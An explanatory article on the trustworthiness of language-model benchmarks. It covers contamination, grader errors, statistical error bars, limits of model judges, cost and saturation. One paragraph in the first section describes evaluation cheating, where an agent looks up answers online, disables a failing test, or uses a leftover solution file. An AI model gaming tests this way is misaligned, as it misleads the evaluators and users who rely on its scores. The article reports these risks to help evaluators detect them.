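# Can published benchmark results for language models still be trusted?

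## What a benchmark score is and what has to hold for it to be trusted

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The best-known benchmarks today test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. When developers release a new model, they usually publish its scores in mathematics, science, coding and other fields, often beside competitors' scores. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these scores. The most capable models, called frontier models, now improve faster than people can build, check and replace the tests, and a score can mislead in several unrelated ways.

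Developers, buyers, investors and regulators all act on benchmark scores. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues describe how developers run benchmarks throughout a model's development as an inexpensive signal of progress and later use the results in marketing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that technology executives recite benchmark scores to shareholders. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the model's strong performance against costlier systems unsettled investors, and major US technology stocks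 temporarily lost over a trillion dollars in value, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, as Eriksson and colleagues point out.

### From a question to a place on a leaderboard

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is one of the simplest benchmarks to follow from end to end. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled it from 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. In one high-school mathematics item, which uses invented units, four daps equal seven yaps, five yaps equal three baps, and the task is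 to find how many daps equal 42 baps. The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. Since 42 baps equal 70 yaps, which equal 40 daps, the correct answer is C.

The harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and limits during a test, places this item inside a longer text. In the original set-up, that text contains a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, up to five example questions with their answers, the item itself, and the word "Answer:", in that order. The model returns probabilities for the possible next pieces of text, and the harness takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's choice.

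A grader then decides whether the answer is correct. For MMLU, the grader only compares the model's letter with the letter in the answer key, and the score is the share of items where they match. The largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored 43.9%. Blind guessing would score 25%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score roughly 90%. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by such scores.

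Multiple-choice letters are easy to compare, but many written answers have more than one acceptable form, such as a fraction and the equivalent decimal. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues gathered 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts. About three quarters of the questions call for a short written answer. The organizers therefore used a second language model, called a model judge, to compare each response with the expert's answer and allow for differences of format. They also kept a further set of questions private to find out whether models had become too closely fitted to the public ones. A set that neither the public nor model developers can see is called a held-out test.

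Coding benchmarks usually test an agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 coding tasks, each a real problem that users or programmers had reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that the project's own programmers had already fixed. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen candidate tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, with three people labelling each task separately.

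One of the tasks comes from SymPy, an algebra library. Somebody had reported that a function named kernS crashed on the input (2\*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The harness gives the agent this report, known as an issue, and the project's code. The agent returns an edited version of the code. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees, so nobody has to read the code to grade it. Tests in the first group failed before the original human repair and passed after it; here, they check that kernS turns the input into the right algebraic expression. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the repair, and check that the agent's changes haven't broken other parts of the software. The task counts as solved only if both groups pass.

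OpenAI no longer relies on this benchmark for frontier models. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination, which is the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in a model's training data. The procedure, in which a model receives an issue and writes a code change that is graded with hidden tests, is still useful to know because the arguments about coding scores depend on its details.

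### Why the test was supposed to stay unseen

Benchmarks are older than language models, and their authority comes from what Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls "one simple trick". Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set. They may do anything they like with the training set while building a model, but they rank the finished models on the test set. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021) recounts that this practice was already in place in December 1988, when the first prototype of TIMIT, a collection of speech recordings, was released on CD-ROM with such a split.

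The split exists because a model can do well on familiar items by storing the answers. A program that held only MMLU's answer key would score 100% on MMLU, but it would have no answer if the 42 baps were changed to 84. People who read a score want to know how the model will do on questions that are not in the benchmark, and performance on items from the training data is poor evidence of that. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) calls training on the test set the most notorious violation of the rules of benchmarking. Researchers were never very strict about the rest of the protocol. Hardt observes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay that statistical theory prescribed a test set locked in a vault, but the field put its test sets on the internet for everyone to use.

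Benchmark designers generally used to specify both the training data and the test. Now, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues explain in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), language model developers assemble their own training data from the web and often keep it secret, while other people write the tests and often publish them. Test items can enter the training data when a developer's software collects a public copy of the benchmark, when the benchmark's author drew on public material, as MMLU's students did, or when an evaluator sends the items to a company's model and the company stores them. An outsider who cannot inspect the training data has no direct way to check for overlap. Of 30 models that Zhang and colleagues examined in 2024, nine came with either open training data or published overlap figures.

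### What a trustworthy score requires

A score is evidence of an ability only if several conditions all hold. The first, which follows from the split between training and test data, is that the model was not trained on the test items. If the daps problem and its answer were in the training text, the model may have picked the correct answer, C, from memory.

The answer key and the grader also have to be right. If the key lists the wrong letter, models that solve the problem lose the mark. Hidden tests can fail in less obvious ways. In the original SWE-bench, from which the 500 verified tasks come, OpenAI found a task whose test required a warning message in one exact wording, although the issue never mentioned a warning. An agent could fully repair the reported fault and still fail. When a model grades the answers, its mistakes can also distort the score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language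 Models* (2026) recommends comparing the model's marks with human marks on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

The model must also have done the work itself. An agent with internet access may look up a benchmark's answers, and an agent that can edit files may disable the test it is failing. An agent may also come across a solution file left in the test environment. The International Network warns evaluators about all three. They are commonly called evaluation cheating, which means getting credit for a task by finding its solution or exploiting its grader instead of doing the task as intended. Using the term does not imply anything about motive. A grader that only runs tests cannot distinguish a copied fix from an original one, so evaluators have to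 read the record of what the agent did or set up automatic checks on it.

A model's score can depend heavily on the test settings. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier subset of the original benchmark, GPT-4 solved anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% of the tasks depending on the agent software around it, according to OpenAI. An evaluator may also run each item once, average over several runs, or count an item as solved if any attempt succeeds, and the last method can only raise the score. The set of items may vary too. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of published models, reports results on the 484 of 500 tasks that it validated on its own infrastructure.

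Identical conditions are not always appropriate, though, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. The International Network therefore wants every model graded the same way but lets the prompts depend on the purpose of the comparison. An evaluator who wants to know the most that each model can achieve may adapt the prompts to each model, as long as this is done on different items from those used for the final score. Readers can judge these choices only if the evaluator publishes them, along with the exact model version and the reasoning effort, a setting for how much work a model does before it answers.

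### How much of a difference is chance

Suppose that all of this is in order and one model scores 80% while another scores 82%. The gap may still be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. A different draw would have produced a somewhat different score, and the standard error is a measure of how much scores would typically vary from draw to draw. For items that earn either one mark or none, it is

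SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. For a score of 80% on 500 items, the formula gives √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), which is about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Precision is expensive, because halving the error takes four times as many items. The same score on MMLU's 14,079 test questions would have a standard error of only 0.3 points.

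When two models are compared, both scores are uncertain. If both models score near 80% on separate draws of 500 items, the standard error of the gap is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, so a lead needs to be about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% standard. Normally both models take the same items, and items that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, so some of the noise cancels when the evaluator compares the two item by item. If their marks have a correlation of 0.5, a value that Miller uses for illustration, a lead of about 3.5 points is enough. A lead of 2 points is too small in either case. Miller also recommends printing the number of items and the standard error with every score. The industry's habit was to put the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

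The simple formula can understate the standard error because it assumes that the items are independent, and often they come in groups. Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from just 12 projects, so its standard error may well be higher than 1.8 points.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates accuracy on the exact items in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The standard error formula suits the wider population, but it overstates the uncertainty for someone who cares only about these 500 items. That person can ignore the variation from sampling questions and need only allow for a model's inconsistency from one run to the next. Two models can therefore differ reliably on a benchmark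 even when it is unclear which is better at similar questions in general. Neither calculation accounts for leaked items or errors in the answer key, which can shift a score by many points while barely changing its standard error.

Developers report results under the names of broad abilities such as reasoning or software engineering, but the tasks are always narrower. SWE-bench Verified consists of repairs to existing Python projects, and the developers who screened it judged that only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced programmer more than an hour. A high score is good evidence that a model can make short repairs like these, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new system. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. According to the International Network, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose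 AI includes a related requirement that evaluators show their results are valid within the test, hold under real-world conditions and can be reproduced.

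## Why tests take longer to make than models take to pass them

Experts need months to get a benchmark's items, answer key and grader right, and models keep improving in the meantime. Two of the hardest benchmarks have histories detailed enough to compare how long they took to build with how quickly models improved.

Humanity's Last Exam began on 16 September 2024, when Scale AI, a data company, asked the public for questions in *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024). Scale AI ran the project with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and they released the questions early in 2025. OpenAI's o1, one of the best models at the time, scored 8.0%. That July, xAI announced a score of 44.4% for its new model Grok 4, according to *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), an essay by one of the exam's contributors. Frontier models gained 30 percentage points on the exam in one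 year, according to Stanford HAI.

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, have risen faster still. When it appeared on 7 November 2024, it had 300 problems in three tiers of difficulty, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest problems to remain beyond models for several years, as QbitAI (量子位) recounts in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026). By April 2025 o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, could solve about 20%, and Epoch AI moved on to a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems.

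FrontierMath Tier 4 launched on 11 July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% in Epoch AI's comparison of leading models, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists two other benchmarks on which it scored 99.9% and 100%.

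The early and late Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven before releasing the second version on 12 June 2026. Faulty problems may have lowered the earlier scores, so these changes could explain part of the rise from 38% to 83.0%.

Most of the Tier 4 problems seem to have been written in the spring of 2025, whereas models needed more than a year to saturate the test. Finding the errors was the slow step. The corrected version came out 11 months after the launch, and models saturated it within another three months.

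### The labour in one hard question

Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems. According to QbitAI, each spent several weeks on a small research project in their own field and then condensed the result into a problem whose answer a program could check. Requiring a checkable answer makes the problems harder to write. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by someone who has helped select problems for mathematics competitions, says creative problems are surprisingly hard to write when the answer has to be a number.

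The problem then had to be too hard for a current model. Epoch AI offered $7,500 for each one that o4-mini could not solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. At that rate, 50 problems would cost $375,000 in fees alone. Problems for the easier tiers were apparently cheaper. On the forum LessWrong, the user flying buttress cites job advertisements offering $300 to $1,000 per problem and roughly estimates that FrontierMath as a whole cost $400,000 to $2 million. The estimate assumes about 1,000 problems, roughly three times as many as Epoch AI published, so the upper end is probably too high.

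To finish Tier 4, Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend in May 2025 and expected them to arrive with a problem prepared. In two days they found ten questions that o4-mini could not solve, or six person-days per question on top of the preparation. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia, posed what he considered a good PhD-level problem in number theory, but the model solved it in about ten minutes, so the work that went into it added nothing to the benchmark.

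Humanity's Last Exam drew on many more people. The *Nature* version of the project's paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), records more than 70,000 attempts to write a question. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which went to human reviewers with graduate degrees. Each question received one to three first-round reviews, and organizers or expert reviewers then decided which to accept. About 6,000 became candidates and 2,500 entered the public set, or roughly one for every 28 attempts. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Most other contributors received only co-authorship.

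Discarding questions that current models can answer makes each new benchmark harder to make than the last, because stronger models answer more of the questions and fewer people can write one that the models get wrong. This filtering also affects which subjects are included. Cesare Ardito, one of the contributors, writes in the blog post *Humanity's last exam* that no question on Galois theory, a heavily studied part of algebra, got past the models. Ardito guessed that the training data covered Galois theory well but not the more obscure calculations that did get through. Low scores at launch therefore partly result from this selection, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges.

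Reviewing problems also takes a long time. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. Having a second expert solve all 350 problems from scratch would probably take more than a thousand hours. Epoch AI instead had mathematicians review each problem and gave a random sample a second review. It reported that the second reviews found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. The 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

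### The cost of running and grading

A benchmark must be run again for every new model. This is cheap for a multiple-choice test, but an agent may work on a single task for days. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an unusually full account of its costs. The benchmark consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and has up to $300 and 72 hours for each problem. One attempt at every problem costs roughly $20,000 per model, so the first five models could have cost about $100,000 in total.

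That sum paid for one attempt per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. It solved one of the five problems in only two of four attempts, and two others in one of three. A model can easily fail a single attempt at a problem it is able to solve, but running the whole benchmark five times would cost about $100,000 per model. All the attempts with Astra cost more than $220,000 in total.

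Grading a test sometimes costs far more than running a model on it. First Proof (2026), a nonprofit project, gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published, and it accepts proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. In October 2026, 30 expert reviewers met for two days to grade five systems on ten problems, a total of 60 reviewer-days for at most 50 solutions. Running GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems had cost $36.

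Using Lean spares the reviewers this work but gives the model more to do. When an OpenAI model settled one of Erdős's problems, the proof in ordinary prose took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep result that the prose proof could cite. A model might therefore find a correct proof and still fail the benchmark because it could not translate the proof into Lean within the $300 limit.

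When no program can check the answers, a benchmark needs the same graders to remain available. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that European executives face, used human experts as graders. Other experts would have given different scores, so as the original experts become unavailable, adding newer models to the comparison becomes impractical without repeating the whole study.

### When the judge is no better than the model

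Model judges could save this labour, but they may be worse than the newest models, which most need evaluating. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) says model judges are popular because human marking is slow and expensive and because human markers disagree.

Suppose a judge model answers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and evaluators use its answers as the key. Model A is right on the same 80 questions and five more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But model A shares 15 of the judge's mistakes and matches the key on 95 questions, while model B shares only five and matches it on 85, so the better model ranks second. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that the ranking always reverses in this way when there are two possible answers and every model is right wherever the judge is. In a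 less extreme test on MMLU's four-option questions, they used Llama 3 70B, which had an accuracy of 79%, to judge ten leading models, and the ranking changed substantially.

A common remedy is to have experts mark a small sample of the answers as well. The evaluator measures the judge's average error on that sample and uses it to correct the score:

corrected score = average judge mark on many answers + average of (expert mark − judge mark) on the sample

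Dorner and colleagues asked how much expert work such a correction can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts' marks on a model's answers. They proved that, even with unlimited judge marks, no unbiased method can make each expert mark count for more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

marks. They then considered a judge that is no better at judging than the model is at the task. In symbols, 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, where a is the share of answers on which the judge agrees with the experts and b is the share that the model gets right. In that case ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the factor cannot exceed 2. At best, the judge halves the number of expert marks.

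Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of them. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. It therefore scores the model at 80%, ten points too low. The simple correction above saves no expert work here, because it requires estimating the judge's error rate, which is as hard as estimating the model's when both make 100 mistakes per 1,000. A better version gives the judge's marks half weight. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8, so about 560 expert marks are as informative as 1,000 would be without the judge. If the judge instead rejects 70 right answers and accepts 30 wrong ones, its agreement is still 90%, but the factor falls to 1.4 and the experts have to mark about 710.

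The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the experts' marks are correct, that the experts mark a random sample, and that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. Dorner and colleagues found a similar limit for judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, at least with the standard correction method.

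In the experiments, which used models from 2024, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of expert marks only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, the gain was often well below the limit. The experiments are old, but the proof does not depend on which models are used.

The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than doing. The judge for Humanity's Last Exam, o3-mini, only has to match each answer to the expert's. Hidden tests and Lean also make checking far easier than solving. *Agent-as-a-Judge* examines judges that follow explicit checking steps, which could make some open-ended tasks much easier to judge than to do. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead accounts for the judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection in its estimate. Knowing more about those rates could save more expert work, but mistakes about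 them would make the corrected score wrong.

Tests are hardest to make for essays, research plans and business decisions, which have no answer key and may take as much skill to judge well as to produce. If a model outperforms non-specialist markers, their marks add little, and evaluators again have to rely on the few specialists who could also have written the questions.

### Who pays, and what earns credit

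AI developers pay for some of the most demanding tests of their own models. OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath problems, owns them and has access to most of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know the details of this arrangement. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4, though Epoch AI kept full control over what it published. First Proof has funding from DARPA (the US defence research agency) and charitable funders, as well as donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. A test that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars needs a funder, and the companies being tested have the most money and the most interest in the result.

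Most of the rewards go to people who write new questions. Humanity's Last Exam offered prizes and co-authorship for accepted questions. It also paid people to report errors after the release, but Scale AI closed that programme on 21 March 2025, and people can find errors long after that.

Maintaining a benchmark takes a good deal of routine work, which Epoch AI logs in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In November 2025 Epoch AI allowed models ten times as much text per problem, because models were increasingly running out, and then retested a selection of recent ones. In January 2026 it found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems. It regraded the old answers to one and, for the other, retested every model that had scored above 10%. Technical errors had also affected 8 of 48 problems during the Grok 4 evaluation. This work makes scores more accurate, but it usually gets only a changelog entry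 rather than the paper that a new benchmark gets.

Academic publishing adds more delay. *Nature* received the paper on Humanity's Last Exam on 7 May 2025, accepted it on 25 November and published it on 28 January 2026, 16 months after the call for questions. The highest score in its main results is GPT-5's 25.3%. More than six months before publication, xAI had announced a score of 44.4%. The two figures may reflect different test settings, but the paper's statement that frontier models consistently show low accuracy was hard to defend by the time the paper came out. The paper does direct readers to a website with newer results.

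Cost can also keep researchers on older models. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), a study of what information model judges need, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the only judge in one of its main sets of experiments. That model had been available since the spring of 2025. The researchers stopped testing a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because of the cost. Their findings may well carry over to newer judges, but confirming this would require paying for more tests.

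### Why the lag may matter less than it seems

A benchmark that models have exhausted may still have served its purpose. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a neural network beat all its rivals on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, in 2012 and set off the deep learning boom. Tier 4 likewise recorded a real advance in mathematics. Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who contributed its last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had always tried numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam even hoped that it would speed up the move to more open-ended tests.

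This is a good answer for people who follow the field's progress, but it is less useful to someone choosing between two current models, who needs a test that still distinguishes them. The scores also have to be accurate while the test is in use, and Tier 4 had a substantial number of faulty problems for most of its useful life.

Using unsolved problems avoids much of the work of writing new ones. For FrontierMath Erdős, the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 problems from an existing catalogue. But such a benchmark can also become outdated quickly. It launched on 1 September 2026, and in October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, including, Epoch AI notes, solutions to many of the benchmark's problems. Models trained after that may have seen the solutions.

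Models can also do part of the work of making and checking tests. Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of the 68 Erdős problems into Lean, though it is still looking for experts to review the translations. When it audited FrontierMath, it used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. That was far more than earlier human reviews of a sample had suggested. The corrected set was ready a month later.

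The limit on model judges matters less here, because a mistaken flag takes up some of a mathematician's time but doesn't change anyone's score. Errors that the models miss can still remain in the benchmark. To find a mistake in the answer to a research-level problem, a model often has to come close to solving the problem itself, so models are likely to help most when a benchmark is already near the end of its useful life.

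## When the best models can no longer be told apart

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models and the top score is close to the highest attainable. The five best scores they found for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, were 99.2%, 99.0%, 98.3%, 98.2% and 98.2%. The gap between OpenAI's o3 in first place and Claude Opus 4 in fifth amounts to five problems.

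If the best models bunch well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace questions to limit contamination, the leading models had bunched at about 79%. Stanford HAI describes a similar pattern on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law. Scores on these tests range from 60% to 90%, and as little as 3 points separates the top 15 models.

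Stagnation can end, and the conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which models' scores clustered until a breakthrough in model design. Before such a breakthrough, it is hard to tell why scores have clustered. The models may share a weakness, the test may be too small to separate them, or the highest achievable score may be below 100%.

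The models may also be about equally good. On Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, ratings have no maximum, so they can't saturate in the usual sense. Yet in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other. On the chess scale that Arena imitates, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the time. A harder test might not separate such models.

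### An index of bunching

Akhtar and colleagues measure bunching with an index that needs only three numbers: the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of items n. The first step is to replace n with a smaller "effective" size, its square root, so that the size of the test does not dominate the result. The standard error of the gap between the two models is then

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

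This is the usual formula for two separate scores, except that √n stands where n would normally be. The second step expresses the gap in standard errors:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The last step turns R into an index S between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²)

If the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap between their scores grows, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below 0.01.

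Suppose the best model scores 92% on 400 items and the fifth scores 90%. The effective size is 20, so the standard error is √(0.0736/20 + 0.09/20), or about 9.0 percentage points. R is 2/9.0, or 0.22, and S is about 0.95, which is very high. Using all 400 items instead reduces the standard error to 2.0 points, which raises R to 0.99 and lowers S to about 0.38, which is moderate.

### What 60 benchmarks had in common

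To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues searched 61 technical reports and similar documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They found 190 benchmarks and kept mainly text-only ones that at least five reports had used and that had reasonably current leaderboards. They then added some to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, and a second person reviewed every entry.

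Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Stronger models have appeared since then, so the count is out of date. The study also tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate.

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No significant difference |
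| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
| Human-written tests resist saturation better than synthetic ones | Expert-written, crowdsourced and synthetic tests | Expert-written tests did better than crowdsourced ones of similar age; synthetic tests were too new to judge |
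| Tests with fixed answer options saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 with fixed options, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests saturate faster | All 60, by age, citations and use in reports | Older tests were somewhat more saturated; popularity made no significant difference after allowing for age |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |

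Many of these properties occur together, so Akhtar and colleagues also analyzed them jointly in a statistical model. Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and larger ones were less so. Keeping the test data private had no reliable effect, and neither did having models write their own answers instead of choosing from options.

The effect of age is weaker than that summary suggests. Among benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest, but the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimize their models for a fixed target. The same figures would also fit a simpler explanation, that older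 benchmarks were designed to test weaker models. The study cannot separate these two explanations, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate causes in general.

The link between test size and saturation comes partly from how the index is calculated. If the scores in the worked example had come from 10,000 items instead of 400, S would have been 0.78 instead of 0.95, with the same models and the same gap between them. The effect is real in that a larger test can detect smaller differences. But the study would probably have found some link even if large and small tests had produced the same spread of scores.

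The finding on private tests has attracted attention because it seems to contradict common advice. It rests on four private benchmarks, while a preprint from February 2026 had counted eight. If keeping a test private halved its chance of saturating, from 50% to 25%, two or more of four private tests would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. A study of this size could therefore easily miss a large benefit.

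Private tests would still be useful even if that result were firm. They are mainly meant to keep questions out of the training data. A completely secret test will still saturate when models learn to do its tasks, but its scores may be more accurate than a public test's all along.

### How much the formula decides

The definition of saturation has two conditions, but the index covers only the first. Akhtar and colleagues treat the highest score any model has reached as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling and the second condition is always met. Scores of 10% and 8% on 400 items give the same S as 92% and 90%, because s(1 − s) is the same for 8% as for 92%. The count of 29 therefore includes stagnated benchmarks as well as saturated ones. LiveBench, whose leading models score 79%, has a higher index than MATH-500.

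*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) partly makes up for this by reporting the top score alongside the index. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Six of seven writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most of those six had top scores well below the maximum. Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering tests with many ambiguous questions, also had top scores well below the maximum.

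Majumdar argues that such tasks have their own ceiling. A model sees only the prompt, so it cannot reliably give an answer that depends on something missing from it. If the missing fact exists, the evaluator can add it to the prompt and raise the ceiling. But the quality of a story depends partly on the reader's taste, and no further information would settle that. This could explain why writing scores level off, but the evidence is weak because the formula for the standard error assumes answers that are right or wrong, while writing scores usually come from judgements of quality. Akhtar and colleagues say that such scores need their own error estimates.

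The square root matters even more. The following table shows five of Akhtar and colleagues' examples recalculated with the full test size. All five drop to a lower bin.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | S with √n | S with n | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
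| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 8.7 |

With the full test size, MATH-500 drops from very high saturation to low, although it does not separate its top five models well. Even if five models were equally good, chance would separate their best and worst scores by about 1.6 ordinary standard errors on average. That gives an S of 0.07, which falls in the "low saturation" bin. Anyone who uses the full size therefore has to move the bin boundaries too.

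The last column is easier to interpret. On LiveBench and MATH-500, the gap between the best model and the fifth is smaller than five equally good models would typically show. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the gap is hard to attribute to chance, yet the study puts this benchmark in the high group. So some of the 29 benchmarks probably still separate the best model from the fifth.

There is some reason to use a larger standard error, though, because the ordinary one leaves out errors that do not shrink as a test grows, such as those from the choice of model judge or the wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that in two sets of model-judged evaluations, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones, which makes the corrected ones roughly two to three times as large. On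 a test of 1,000 items, the square root makes the standard error 5.6 times as large, which looks excessive even compared with those corrections. Akhtar and colleagues also had to rely on public leaderboards, which often differ in their test settings and leave out new models.

### Why the order at the top is mostly luck

Suppose the five leading models on MATH-500 all had a true accuracy of 98.6%, the average of their scores. Each score would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, and if the scores were independent, chance alone would produce an average gap of 1.2 points between the highest and lowest. The actual gap was 1.0 points. Chance produces a smaller gap when models answer the same questions, but with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the gap would still average about 0.9 points. The scores therefore provide little evidence that the first model is more accurate than the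 fifth.

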